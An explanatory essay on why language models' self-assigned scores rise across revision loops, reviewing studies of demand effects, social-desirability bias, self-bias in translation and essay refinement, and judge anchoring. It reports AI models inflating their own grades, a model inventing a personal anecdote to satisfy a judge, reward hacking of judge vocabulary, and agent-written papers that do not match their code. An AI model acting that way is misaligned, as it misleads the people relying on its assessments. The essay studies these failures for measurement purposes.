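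Something similar could happen in a scored revision loop. A model that has just listed every fault in a notice may grade the next version more strictly. In the score equation, the constant a would then be lower for the second grade than for the first, so it would no longer cancel out. The second score would understate the improvement, so the steps that create an expectation of progress might also hide some of it.

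### From volunteers to models

A language model has no campus gossip to listen to, but there are two plausible routes by which it could acquire a similar habit.

One reason a model might raise its score after a revision is the text it learns from. Writing manuals print a clumsy paragraph and then a better one. Programmers describe their changes as fixes, and scientists answering a referee explain how they dealt with each complaint. People sometimes make a text worse by revising it, but they seldom say so. A model trained to predict such text should learn that praise is more likely after a revision than before it. It predicts grades the same way, so after a draft, a score of 7, a list of faults and a rewrite, an 8 or a 9 is likely whatever the rewrite contains.

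The other route is training on human approval. In a common method, people compare pairs of answers, and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. Someone who has asked for a better notice and can't easily judge the result may prefer the answer in which the model reports a 9 to the one in which it reports another 7. Many such choices could have the same effect as the 25-cent bonus. Developers can also train models not to inflate their scores, as Shao and colleagues did when they rewarded a proof-writing model for matching the verifier's score. Both routes are inferences from how developers build models. They make a demand effect likely enough to test for, but they don't show how large it would be.

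There is more direct evidence that a model's ratings depend on whether it appears to be taking a test. In *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024) gave models a 100-item personality questionnaire with answers from 1 to 5. They sent the questions in batches of different sizes, starting a new session for each batch. A personality test is hard to recognize from a single question but obvious from twenty. GPT-4's average scores changed as follows.

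| Trait | One question at a time | Twenty at a time | Shift, in human standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.31 | 4.09 | 1.40 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.25 | 4.20 | 1.42 |
| Extraversion | 3.00 | 3.74 | 0.89 |
| Agreeableness | 3.64 | 4.41 | 1.20 |
| Neuroticism | 2.87 | 2.02 | 1.11 |

Every trait moved in the direction people generally find attractive, by an average of 1.20 human standard deviations. The other models shifted the same way. When asked ten questions at a time, GPT-4 shifted by 1.06 standard deviations and Llama 3 by 0.98, but Claude 3 Haiku shifted by only 0.29 and Llama 2 by 0.18.

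A larger batch changes the apparent purpose of the questions, but it also lets the model keep its answers consistent, which might exaggerate any leaning it already has. Salecha and colleagues therefore ran a version in which GPT-4 answered one question at a time but was told in the prompt that it was completing a personality survey. Telling it this had about the same effect as showing it five questions together. A tendency to agree with statements explains at most part of the result. When negated wording meant that a desirable answer required disagreement, the shift shrank by about half but did not disappear.

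Salecha and colleagues also asked the models where the questions came from. Given five questions, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 recognised a personality survey more than 90% of the time, and GPT-3.5 did so 45% of the time. Recognition alone can't explain the shifts in scores, because Claude 3's scores shifted less than GPT-4's even though it recognised the survey just as reliably.

Salecha and colleagues tested models that are now mainly of historical interest, but the effect persisted in the next generation. In *Social Desirability Bias in Large Language Models Completing Health Screening Questionnaires*, O'Malley (2026) tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o1 and o1-mini on questionnaires about anxiety, depression, drinking and lifestyle. Each model answered 100 times with the items presented separately and 100 times with the full questionnaire in view. With the full questionnaire, the models reported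 fewer symptoms and healthier habits. Average scores for depression and anxiety fell by up to 11.9 points, or 1.3 human standard deviations. The smaller models shifted more on mental health, and the larger reasoning models shifted more on lifestyle.

Both studies make the right kind of comparison, keeping the question the same and changing only its surroundings. But they concern looking good, which is Rosenberg's motive more than Orne's. That motive could inflate both grades in a loop equally. The studies do show that a detail as small as how many questions are on a page can change a model's numbers a lot.

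Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI came closer to Orne's idea in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026) by varying what the model believed others wanted. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement-learning run that included no safety training, and taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions more often did what they had been taught the grader wanted. Reinforcement learning can thus strengthen a model's tendency to act on its beliefs about what a grader rewards.

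This only partly supports the training route, because in the librarian's chat the model is the grader, and the expectation of a better score comes from the user and the procedure. A model that learned to favour graders over users might even ignore the librarian's hope for a better score. Højmark and colleagues also studied training without the safety stage that a released model would normally go through.

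### Does a model have to want anything?

Orne's volunteers cared about science and hoped not to ruin the experiment. Nobody has shown that a language model has such hopes, so it may seem a mistake to describe its scores in terms of a "good subject".

The objection counts against the word "wants", but the behavioural claim doesn't need it. Let x be a text, c the context in which a model grades it and c₀ a neutral context. Then

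D(x, c) = E[S | x, c] − E[S | x, c₀]

where E[S | x, c] is the average score over many runs. If D is greater than zero after a request to improve, the context has raised the score. Nothing in the definition refers to a motive. It requires only that the score depend on cues other than the text, as the questionnaire answers did. Orne didn't claim that his participants knew what they were doing either.

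A harder objection is that responding to the context may be perfectly reasonable. Revised texts usually are better, and a grader that can't judge quality exactly ought to use what it knows. Suppose that it combines its reading of the text, r, with the typical quality of texts of that kind, m, and gives its reading a weight of w:

score = wr + (1 − w)m

In an invented example, the grader judges the notice to be worth 7 from its text and gives that judgment a weight of 0.8. The other 0.2 goes to the typical score for that kind of draft. If first drafts are typically worth 6, the notice scores 0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × 6 = 6.8 as a first draft. If revised notices are typically worth 8, the same text scores 7.2 as a revision. The score rises by 0.4 points without the grader trying to please anyone or making a reasoning error.

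For the librarian, the extra 0.4 is still misleading. She already knew that the notice was a revision, and she wanted to learn whether this one was any good. A score that includes that information presents part of what she already knew as a new finding. The effect should also be largest where quality is hardest to see. A grader that can check every clause of a logical formula can give its reading a weight close to 1, so the label "revised" should hardly matter. The label can affect the score much more when the grader is judging the originality of an economics paper.

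An experimenter could separate reasonable inference from habit by telling the grader that a coin toss decided which texts to call revised. The label would then carry no information, so reasonable inference would not raise the score. If the score still rose, the grader would be responding to the word "revised" itself.

### Is this just sycophancy?

AI researchers call it sycophancy when a model tells users what they seem to want to hear. They also train models to follow instructions, including implied ones. "Demand effect" may just be an older name for either sycophancy or instruction-following.

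Instruction-following explains the rewritten notice better than it explains the higher score. The librarian asked for a better notice and an honest score, and a model that raises the score without improving the notice provides neither. Still, a model may confuse the two requests and treat a higher score as part of the improvement she asked for. Claude Haiku 4.5 similarly seems to have treated a request to reconsider its Codenames clues as a request to change them.

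Sycophancy is a closer fit, but the term usually describes a model agreeing with an opinion the user has stated or praising work the user has written. In a revision loop, the model wrote the text, and the user may have expressed no opinion or may not even be present. One could stretch "sycophancy" to cover a response to any expectation, which would make a demand effect one kind of sycophancy.

The older idea of a demand effect is still useful because it directs attention to the procedure, which sometimes suggests a different answer from the one the user wants. Suppose the librarian likes the first notice and asks for a new version only because her manager insists. Sycophancy should favour the first notice, but the sequence of draft, criticism and rewrite suggests that the second should score higher. Or suppose she says a careless colleague cut the notice in a hurry, and she plainly hopes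 that no harm was done. A sycophantic grader should keep the score up, while one that follows the expected direction of change should lower it. The same training could produce both tendencies, so a demand effect need not be a separate mechanism inside the model. It is still a separate source of measurement error, and removing the user's opinions from the prompt may not remove it.

### What should happen if demand is at work

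The demand explanation predicts that if the librarian shows a model the same notice twice and says the second time that it is a revision, the score will rise. Better writing could not explain that rise, because the text is the same. Experiments that grade unchanged text under different labels test this prediction directly.

A second prediction is that the rise should shrink under blind re-scoring, where a new session grades each version without being told who wrote it or that it was revised. If the score rose from 7 to 9 in the chat, but only from 7 to 7.5 when the same model graded blind, the context would be the most likely cause of the other 1.5 points. If the full rise remained, that would suggest the text had changed in a way the model scores higher, though the change might only be added length or polish, which can raise blind scores too.

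The third and most distinctive prediction is that the score of an unchanged text should fall when the context implies that the text got worse. For example, the librarian might say that the notice has been through an old translation program and back, or that someone shortened it without reading it. A model that has only learned to give later versions higher scores would raise the score anyway.

| If the rise comes from | Unchanged text, called a revision | Both versions scored blind | Unchanged text, decline expected |
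|---|---|---|---|
| Better work | No change | Rise remains | No change |
| A demand effect | Score rises | Rise shrinks | Score falls |
| A habit of scoring later versions higher | Score rises | Rise shrinks | Score rises |
| Keeping lucky scores | No change on average | Rise shrinks | No change on average |

Blind re-scoring alone would not show whether rising scores answer an implied request. It removes the request, but it also grades each version afresh, which removes the advantage of a version that was kept because of one lucky score. Tests that re-score unchanged text separate these effects better, as long as the experimenter averages over many runs and hides the earlier score. A model that sees an earlier 7 may score close to 7 again, which would hide a real demand effect.

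Two further predictions come from the human studies. If models resemble the students in Conway and Ross's study, a model that regrades its first draft after rewriting it should give that draft less than the original 7. Stricter standards could also lower that grade, but they should lower the rewrite's grade too. If Orne was right about blatant cues, telling the model "I expect at least a 9 this time" may raise the score less than a plain request to revise and regrade, or may even lower it.

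## Whether outside measures rise with the self-scores

Blind re-scoring and false labels can show whether context affects a model's grades, but not whether the work has improved. That requires applying an outside measure to each version and comparing the result with the self-score. Two groups did this in 2024 over several rounds of revision, with models that newer ones have since replaced. In both studies the self-scores rose much more than quality did, but the revision loops were so different that a single cause is unlikely to explain both results.

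### Ten rounds of translation

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Pride and Prejudice*, set out to measure how far models overrate their own output. They define self-bias as

Bias = (1/n) Σ (E[θ̂_i] − θ_i)

Here n is the number of outputs, E[θ̂_i] is the score the model would give output i on average, and θ_i is that output's true quality on the same scale. If a model gives −2 and −4 to two translations that deserve −10 and −6, it overrates them by 8 and 2 points, so its self-bias is 5.

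A steady self-bias cancels out between two scores, so what matters in a scored revision loop is whether it grows:

change in self-bias = change in self-score − change in quality

When b equals 1 in the earlier score equation, a version's self-bias is the average of a + D + e. Since a is constant, any growth in self-bias must come from the context and biases in D or from noise (e) that no longer averages to zero.

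Xu and colleagues tested six models: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Gemini and three smaller open ones. In the main task, each model translated 100 sentences from each of four languages (Yoruba, Javanese, Armenian and Igbo) into English, then criticised and rewrote its translations for ten rounds. The models graded by listing the errors they saw rather than choosing a score. Each minor error took off 1 point and each major error 5, on a scale from 0 for a flawless translation down to −25.

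The grading prompt contained the source sentence, the current translation and some worked examples from other sentences. It included no earlier version or score, and no indication that the translation was a revision. However, the loop kept a rewrite only if it scored higher than the previous version.

The main outside measure was BLEURT, a program that compares a translation with a reference translation. Xu and colleagues converted its output to the −25 to 0 scale using 28,125 human-rated translations. The BLEURT scores of GPT-4 and Gemini did not improve over ten rounds, while their self-scores rose. Self-bias grew in all four languages.

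As a check, a graduate student used the reference translations to mark 50 Yoruba translations from each of three models before revision and 50 after the tenth round.

| Model | Human score | Self-score | Self-bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | −15.0 → −15.1 | −6.92 → −0.52 | 8.06 → 14.6 |
| Gemini | −17.3 → −18.3 | −8.92 → −0.72 | 9.62 → 17.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | −22.2 → −21.9 | −2.61 → −0.03 | 19.6 → 21.9 |

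GPT-4's self-score rose by 6.4 points, while the human score fell by 0.1. With one rater and 50 translations per condition, a small change in quality could have gone undetected, but a six-point gain would probably have shown up. Gemini's averages imply a starting self-bias of about 8.4, not the reported 9.62. Using 8.4 would make the increase in its self-bias larger.

GPT-3.5 overrated its work by far the most, but its self-bias grew the least because its self-scores started near perfect and had little room to rise. A developer who looked only at the rise in self-scores would have thought GPT-3.5 was the least biased of the three models.

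One Yoruba sentence is about four-month-old mice that used to have diabetes and no longer do. GPT-4's first translation described "four rats without diabetes that have developed diabetes". The human score and GPT-4's own score were both −11. The first revision changed this to "four healthy rats that have developed diabetes", which got −12 from the human and −10 from GPT-4. The second revision replaced "healthy" with "non-diabetic". The human score went back to −11, but GPT-4 found no errors and gave it a 0.

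All three versions have the wrong animal, turn an age into a number of animals and reverse the course of the disease. Under the loop's rule, a translation that scores 0 also can't be revised further, because 0 is the highest possible score.

GPT-4 fixed the sentence when another program found the errors. Xu and colleagues repeated the exercise with InstructScore, which had access to the reference translation but gave GPT-4 only the location, type and severity of each error. After two revisions, GPT-4 had translated the mice, their age and their recovery correctly, and the human score was −1. With this kind of feedback, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini all improved steadily on BLEURT.

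### Why the translators' scores rose

A demand effect like the one in the librarian's chat can't explain the rise in these scores, because the grader had no information about whether anyone had asked for an improvement. Although the results are often read as evidence that models flatter themselves when asked to improve, Xu and colleagues' other experiments suggest better explanations.

One possibility is that the revisions did improve something. UniEval, a program that rates several qualities of a text, rated the English as more fluent and easier to understand over the ten rounds. A model with a weak grasp of Yoruba can't reliably check a translation's accuracy, but it can judge whether the English reads well. If it lists fewer errors when the English is smoother, its score reflects a real improvement in fluency, not accuracy.

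Familiar style may have contributed too. Xu and colleagues had a separate system translate 100 Yoruba sentences, then asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini to paraphrase the translations, without asking for improvements. The test had no refinement loop and no rule for keeping the better version. GPT-4 and Gemini had scored the original translations more harshly than BLEURT did. After the paraphrasing, BLEURT scores fell, but the models rated their own wording as an improvement, and self-bias rose for all three.

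The rule for choosing which version to keep can inflate scores even without revision. In another experiment, three open models each produced between 1 and 32 translations of a sentence and kept the one with the highest self-score, without criticising or rewriting any of them. Self-bias rose from 8.75 with a single translation to 20.9 with 32 for LLaMA2-7B, from 12.4 to 18.5 for Mixtral, and from 14.8 to 18.5 for DeepSeekMoE.

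The study also included two tasks in which a program could check the result exactly. In one, the models had to write a text containing about 30 given words, and a version scored 1 if it contained them all and 0 otherwise. Revision raised the share of GPT-3.5's texts that used every word from about 2% in the first version to about 20% by the fifth round. But the model's own estimate of its success rose much faster, and the real improvement then levelled off. The self-scores here rose partly because the work was better and partly because the model did not detect missing words.

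The other task was a set of 100 mathematics problems, with each solution either right or wrong. Self-bias grew again, and it also grew in a variant where the model replaced its answer with the most common one among ten new attempts. That suggests a model can become too confident in an answer just because it keeps arriving at it.

Larger model size helped somewhat. In the Yoruba task, the self-bias of the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA2 model levelled off after the fifth round, while it kept growing in the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions.

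### Essays with three kinds of judge

*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* gives stronger evidence about human judgments of quality. The researchers started with 23 personal essays from college applications. GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 played both author and judge, and revised each essay five times. The researchers tested four settings for how much of the earlier dialogue each role could see, which produced 92 series of six essays per model.

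They recruited 23 people with a background in the humanities and had three of them rate each essay. No rater saw two versions from the same series, which was sensible because a person who has read an earlier draft may expect the next one to be better.

Two model judges also scored the essays. The online judge worked inside the loop and had access to earlier drafts, comments and scores. The offline judge was the same model with the same instructions, but it had no access to that history, and its scores did not affect the revisions.

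With GPT-3.5, the online judge roughly agreed with the human raters on the original essays. Its scores then rose and stayed high, while the human scores fell at the last revision. The offline judge's scores remained close to the human ones.

Something in the dialogue must have raised the online judge's scores. GPT-3.5's preference for its own essays can't alone explain the rise, because the offline judge had the same preferences and scored the same essays, but did not inflate its scores in the same way. Lucky scores can't be the reason either, because the loop kept every revision regardless of its score.

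The offline judge comes close to blind re-scoring, and the rise in scores was smaller with it, as the demand explanation predicts. But it wasn't entirely blind, because the instructions for both model judges included the line "I will improve my essay according to your feedback", which announces a revision in advance. Only the online judge could see that the revision had taken place.

### Was the judge rewarding obedience?

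The dialogue contained earlier drafts, earlier scores and the judge's own advice, so it's hard to tell which of them raised the scores. The online judge may have given the author credit for doing as it was told. The two sample dialogues the researchers published make this look plausible.

In one example, GPT-3.5 scored an essay by a student who had struggled to lead a choral speaking team. It gave the essay 5 for details, and its feedback was that the essay lacked vivid sensory descriptions. The essay already opened with howling wind, heavy rain and muddy water, and the rewrite mostly rephrased that description. GPT-3.5 gave the rewrite 8 for details, and this time its feedback cited the essay's "vivid sensory descriptions" as a strength.

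Next the judge asked how the experience had shaped the student's leadership. The author added two sentences saying, in general terms, that it had. The score for depth went from 7 to 9.

GPT-4's sample essay was a short piece about happiness. Its judge asked for personal anecdotes, so the model invented a lonely semester at college and, after a further request, a cheerful lawyer friend called Lisa. The score for depth rose from 7 to 9 and then to 10. A made-up life story is a serious fault in a college application, but an outside measure can miss it too. The rubric listed honest writing as one mark of a top score for style, yet a human rater who saw only the finished essay couldn't have known that the model had invented Lisa.

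If the online judge's advice was good and the author followed it well, the essay deserved a higher score, and the offline judge and the human raters should have given it one too. With GPT-3.5 they mostly did not, which suggests that the online judge was also rewarding the act of following its advice. This is an inference, because no condition in the experiment removed the advice while keeping the earlier drafts and scores.

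At the third revision in the same GPT-3.5 dialogue, the author appears to have returned the essay unchanged, even though it was told not to copy. The judge lowered depth from 9 to 8 and details from 9 to 7, so it did not always give later versions higher scores. It may have responded to the lack of progress, or the scores may have varied by chance. The judge was also told to suggest improvements even to good essays, and it did so this time but not in the previous round.

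A simple demand explanation also doesn't easily account for the effect of shared history. The online judge's scores diverged clearly from the human scores when author and judge each saw one previous round, and diverged further when each saw three. When one saw one round and the other saw three, the difference between the judge's scores and the human scores was not statistically significant. If demand alone caused the inflation, only the judge's view of the history should directly affect its grading, so a judge that sees three rounds should inflate its scores whatever the author sees.

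The researchers suggest that a shared history leads the author and the judge to misread the rubric in the same way, so the author makes changes that the judge wrongly rewards. That explanation fits the pattern, but each arrangement had only 23 starting essays, and a difference that isn't statistically significant may still be real. The experiment needs to be repeated to check the pattern.

GPT-3.5's improvement was real for grammar and punctuation, where the human scores kept rising along with the online judge's. For the other qualities in the rubric, such as style, depth and detail, the human scores levelled off after one revision or later declined. GPT-4 did better overall. Its online judge scored the middle versions too high, but the human scores rose in the later rounds and narrowed the gap between the two.

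### How the two loops differ

| | Translation loop | Essay loop |
|---|---|---|
| What the grader saw | The source sentence and current version | Earlier drafts, comments and scores as well |
| Which revisions the loop kept | Only those with a higher self-score | All of them |
| Main outside measure | BLEURT, with one human rater as a check | Three human raters per essay |
| Could the grader see the main faults? | Only if it understood the source language | Mostly, from the essay and rubric |

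The translation grader saw no history, so history can't explain its inflated scores. The essay loop kept every revision, so selecting revisions with high scores can't explain the inflation there. There must be at least two ways for self-scores to rise faster than quality, and a developer who prevents one may not prevent the other.

Starting a new conversation for each grade would have removed most of the inflation in GPT-3.5's essay scores. It did not help GPT-4 with Yoruba, where every grade already came from a prompt without history. A fresh grader still has to be able to detect the errors, which is easier in an essay about leadership than in a translation from a language the model handles poorly.

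Many people combine the two loops by asking for revisions in one long chat, where the model can see its earlier grades, and then keeping the version that scored highest. Neither study tested this combination, so it isn't known whether the two kinds of inflation would add together.

### Newer models

The models in both studies were weak by current standards, and larger models did better in each, which leaves open whether newer models still have the problem. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested 34 more recent models on 1,000 difficult problems in 11 fields, including law, mathematics and the humanities. GPT-4.1 marked the answers to each problem against its own checklist of about ten yes-or-no questions. Six experts with doctorates reviewed 854 of the checklist questions and found 96.1% of them appropriate.

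Each model answered and could then revise its answer up to four times. In one condition it received no feedback, and in the other it was told after each turn which checklist items it had failed. The table gives the percentage of answers that satisfied every item.

| Model | First answer | Fifth turn, no feedback | Fifth turn, with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5 | 31.3 | 94.7 |
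| GPT-5 | 27.5 | 29.1 | 79.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 23.4 | 21.8 | 95.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7 | 20.8 | 98.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.1 | 7.9 | 91.4 |

Without feedback, the largest gain for any model in the main results was 2.6 points and the largest loss was 2.5. The measure is strict, because an answer that goes from meeting five of ten requirements to meeting nine gets no credit. These figures are also averages across fields, and the results differed between fields. In law, Claude Opus 4.1 gained 7.8 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 5.0.

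The models could make the necessary changes once they knew what to change. When Lee and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the full checklist, but no advice on how to satisfy it, its score rose from 29.5% to 75.8%. Huang and colleagues' objection about the missing concepts applies here too, because a model given the checklist in its first prompt might have done nearly as well without revising.

*RefineBench* has no self-scores, so it can't show directly whether they would have risen. The closest thing to a self-score is the model's decision to stop revising, which implies the answer is good enough. Most models stopped around the third or fourth turn, when even the best of them satisfied the whole checklist less than a third of the time. Models that revised for longer tended to score lower.

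DeepSeek-R1's behaviour suggests one reason why extra turns helped so little. After its first answer, it used 69.7% less reasoning and did far less checking and correcting. In one example, by the third turn it was mainly confirming that its previous answer was consistent and needed no real changes.

Smaller experiments with recent models have found similar results. *Agent-as-Peer-Debriefer* (2026) had GPT-5 revise its own codebook, a set of labels for analysing qualitative data such as interviews. Revision without outside help improved agreement with reference codes marginally at most. Asking the model to revise from a specific perspective, such as that of a relevant theory, produced larger and more consistent gains.

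In *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (November 2026), models wrote and repeatedly revised their own system prompts, the standing instructions that shape all their answers. A model adopted a new prompt if it judged the prompt to be an improvement. The researchers later generated answers with and without a model's first self-written prompt and had the same model compare them blind. The self-written prompt won only 9 of 16 comparisons, so the model's blind judgment often failed to confirm an improvement it had adopted. The sample is tiny, and the judge was still the model.

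Training can widen the difference between self-scores and accuracy. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) describes training Google's Gemma 3 on school mathematics with the model's own verdicts as the reward. In one run, the share of its answers that the model judged correct rose from 65.2% to 81.3% after a single round of training, while the share that were correct went from 24.2% to 23.4%. The same thing happened in three of five runs, and in the other two the share it judged correct fell slightly.

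After the training in the first run, a different model, Qwen3-4B, also accepted a larger share of wrong answers, 61.7% compared with 34.5% before. When Qwen3-4B solved each problem itself before checking the answer, and its verdicts were used as the reward, its pass rate stayed very close to the true accuracy. A second model is therefore a weak outside measure if it reads the same persuasive solution before solving the problem itself.

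### Better wording and the same science

Some reviewers for AI conferences now use language models to write their reviews. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports that 21% of the reviews at one recent leading AI conference were AI-generated, and that these reviews gave scores about a point higher on average. These are not self-scores, because the models are grading other people's work. But a rewritten paper often has the same data and methods as the original, so peer review is a good place to see how much wording alone can affect a score.

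*Style Over Substance?* (Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) used 504 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a major machine-learning conference. Claude Opus 5 wrote a confident and a hesitant version of each paper, with instructions to keep the claims, evidence and structure the same. For example, a task that "poses a clear methodological challenge" in the confident version "appears challenging" in the hesitant one. Six other models then reviewed the versions separately.

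All six gave the confident version the higher score between 1.3 and 7 times as often as the hesitant one. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the confident version scored higher on 40% of papers, the hesitant one scored higher on 6%, and the rest tied. With a pass mark of 4.5 out of 10, 21.0% of the papers would have passed only with confident wording, and 2.8% only with hesitant wording. Changing how much the papers sounded like the work of a native English speaker had much less effect.

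Hesitant wording seems to have lowered scores more than confident wording raised them. The hesitant versions contained 13.6 hedges per thousand words, compared with 1.5 in the originals, and all six models scored them lower. Only GPT-5.5 and Gemma 3 scored the confident versions significantly higher than the originals. An author who revises a paper to admit its real uncertainties could therefore make it more honest but lower its score.

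Another objection is that a hedged claim is weaker, so a reviewer may fairly give it less credit. Macharla Vasu and colleagues tried to prevent such changes in meaning, and the papers' content stayed largely intact according to automatic checks. The hesitant versions scored lowest on factual consistency, at 0.895 out of 1, but this rose to 0.935 when the researchers removed the hedges and emphatic words before comparing.

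Li, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-REVal*, simulated whole cycles of review and revision. In the updated version of their study, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed the papers, and a model revised the low-scoring ones following the reviews. After one revision, the average scores of human-written papers rose by 0.26 to 0.30 points on a ten-point scale. Some of this rise would probably have happened without the revision, because papers chosen for their low scores tend to score a little higher the next time.

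The researchers then checked whether the revision had dealt with the complaints that appeared in the first review but not the second. Rewriting could have resolved 174 of these complaints, and it resolved 81 (46.55%). The other 93 were missing from the second review even though the problems were still in the paper. Another 56 complaints were also missing, though no rewriting could have fixed them, such as requests for new comparisons with other methods. A reviewer may drop a complaint by chance, since two reviews of the same paper will differ. A fall in the number of complaints is therefore poor evidence that an author has fixed the problems.

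When a model polished papers by human authors, rewriting 40% of the text without changing the content, their average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94. That gain of 0.25 is nearly as large as the gain from revising in response to a full set of reviews, though the comparison is rough because the two experiments used different sets of papers.

The reviewing models also gave higher scores to papers that a model had written than to human papers on the same topics, even though the model had predicted its experimental results instead of running the experiments. Li and colleagues took the 15 pairs in which the reviewers favoured the model's paper by the widest margin and showed them to people with graduate training in computer science, without revealing who had written each paper. In 30 judgments, these readers chose the human paper 17 times and the model's paper 10 times, with three ties.

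But scores did not rise for papers about the limits and risks of AI systems, which stayed near the bottom through five revisions. GPT-5.5 gave them an average of 5.00 at the start and 4.75 at the end. Human reviewers at the actual conference had rated these papers between 4.5 and 6.5 and had accepted several of them. The revisions did not overcome the models' tendency to score this subject low.

A system that revises text to raise a grader's score will tend to find whatever the grader rewards. *APRES* (2026) describes a system that revised papers for up to 120 rounds to raise a predicted score. It worked best on borderline papers, which its developers take as a sign that it improved presentation more than science. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) reports a more extreme case, in which a prompt change made a defect-finding system use the vocabulary its judge rewarded.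 The judge then approved 80.0% of the system's explanations, up from 23.1%, but the system's precision in finding defects stayed the same.

Blind re-scoring would not remove these effects, because the wording is part of the text. The grader needs access to something other than the prose to detect them.

In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) show how much difference this access can make. They had three AI agents carry out computer science research projects from idea to finished paper, with a round of self-refinement at each stage. An automated reviewer that read only the papers gave those by Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, an average score of 5.45, about the same as its average for human submissions to ICLR 2025.

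Other model reviewers, who could also open the code and experimental logs, scored Claude Code's papers 0.85 points lower. When Zhang and colleagues inspected the files themselves, they found that 31% of Claude Code's papers didn't match their own code or results. The figure was 5% for Codex, running GPT-5.4, and 77% for Kimi Code, running K2.5. The researchers judged none of the 117 papers good enough for a leading conference.

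## Whether scores move when the text stays the same

The reviewers who opened Claude Code's files gave lower scores because they had learned something new about the work. A grader that reads the same text twice and learns nothing relevant in between has no such reason to change its score. Grading the same text twice is therefore the clearest test of whether context affects a grade. The experimenter doesn't need human raters or an answer key, because the quality of the text is the same both times.

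Such a test measures only the effect of the piece of context that the experimenter changes. Researchers have mostly changed small things, such as a label, an earlier score, or where the text appears in the conversation, and none of their experiments reproduces the librarian's whole chat.

### Twenty answers and an invented score

*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* reports a large test of this kind by researchers at Infobip, a communications company. They had GPT-5.2 write one answer to each of 20 tasks, five each in summarising, code review, creative writing and factual questions. They asked for competent but unexceptional work, which they expected to score 3 to 5 on a scale from 0 to 5.

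Eight other models then graded the answers using three prompts: one with no history, one with a revision label, and one with that label, an attempt number and an earlier score. The researchers drew the earlier scores at random between 0 and 3.99, so all were below the pass mark of 4. Nothing in the prompt indicated that the score was invented.

Each judge graded each answer 100 times with each prompt at each of four levels of output randomness. About 185,000 of the 192,000 gradings gave a usable score. The table compares the third prompt with the first.

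| Judge | Change in average score | 95% interval | Change in share of answers passed, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.706 | −1.139 to −0.245 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.411 | −0.457 to −0.361 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.269 | −0.326 to −0.221 | −4.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.254 | −0.298 to −0.208 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.233 | −0.324 to −0.150 | −8.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.072 | −0.130 to −0.001 | −5.7 |
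| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.025 | −0.050 to −0.001 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.009 | −0.054 to 0.038 | +4.2 |

Scores fell for seven of the eight judges by more than the choice of tasks would explain, although two of the drops were tiny. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's average fell by 0.71 points, and it failed many answers it would otherwise have passed. Its drop varied a lot from task to task, which is why the interval is wide.

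The drop also varied with the kind of work. Across the judges, scores fell by 0.34 points for factual answers, 0.32 for summaries and 0.28 for creative writing, but by only 0.05 for code review. Code review may be the least affected because graders rely on context most when quality is hard to see, and a judge can trace what code does. The drop for factual answers fits this idea less well, unless the judges didn't know the facts and had nothing to check the answers against.

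### The revision label alone

The third prompt changes several things at once, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the word "revision". The paper charts that effect separately for every judge but gives exact figures for only two cases. The effect is generally less negative than that of the full third prompt.

One is a single piece of creative writing. GPT-4.1 gave it an average of 5.00 with no label, 4.80 as a revision and 4.36 with the attempt number and earlier score. Splitting the total drop into its two parts gives

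−0.64 = −0.20 − 0.44

so the label accounts for about a third of it. But 5 was the top of the scale, which means the label could only lower the score or leave it where it was. This case therefore can't test the prediction that an unchanged text will score higher when someone calls it a revision. The researchers also chose this task because it seemed likely to show a strong effect.

The other case is a set of 222 messages that an older model had miscategorized when checking whether they complied with the rules for marketing campaigns. GPT-4.1 categorized 21.6% of them correctly with no label and 23.0% with the revision label, a difference of only three messages. When the prompt also contained the older model's wrong answer, GPT-4.1 got only 11.3% right, about half as many.

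An older experiment is closer to a revision chat. In *Justice or Prejudice?*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024) had six models score refined answers to open-ended questions on a ten-point scale, with and without the refinement history.

| Judge | Refined answer alone | With its history | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 5.23 | 4.94 | −0.29 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 8.31 | 8.45 | +0.14 |
| GPT-4o | 7.44 | 7.20 | −0.24 |
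| GLM-4 | 7.64 | 7.73 | +0.09 |
| Claude 3.5 | 7.51 | 7.68 | +0.17 |
| Qwen2 | 7.29 | 7.39 | +0.10 |

Four scores rose and two fell, and the average change was almost zero. Even these small shifts may not come from expecting an improvement, because the history includes the original answer, which might make the refined one look better by comparison or show how little had changed.

Newer models also respond to labels, but an average can hide how much. In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) had three models grade four documents under various filenames, 152 times for each combination. When the filename named an AI model as the source, the average score out of ten changed by −0.09 points for GPT-6.1 Sol, +0.12 for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and −0.20 for Gemini 4 Argon, compared with a neutral filename or one with a person's name.

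The shifts for individual documents were much larger. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored a sample exam answer 0.75 points higher when the filename contained Claude's name rather than a rival's, but it scored a book extract 0.56 points lower with the same change. In a small trial, the effect also seemed to depend on whether the model received the document as pasted text or as an uploaded file. The librarian has only one notice, so a shift specific to that notice matters more to her than an average close to zero.

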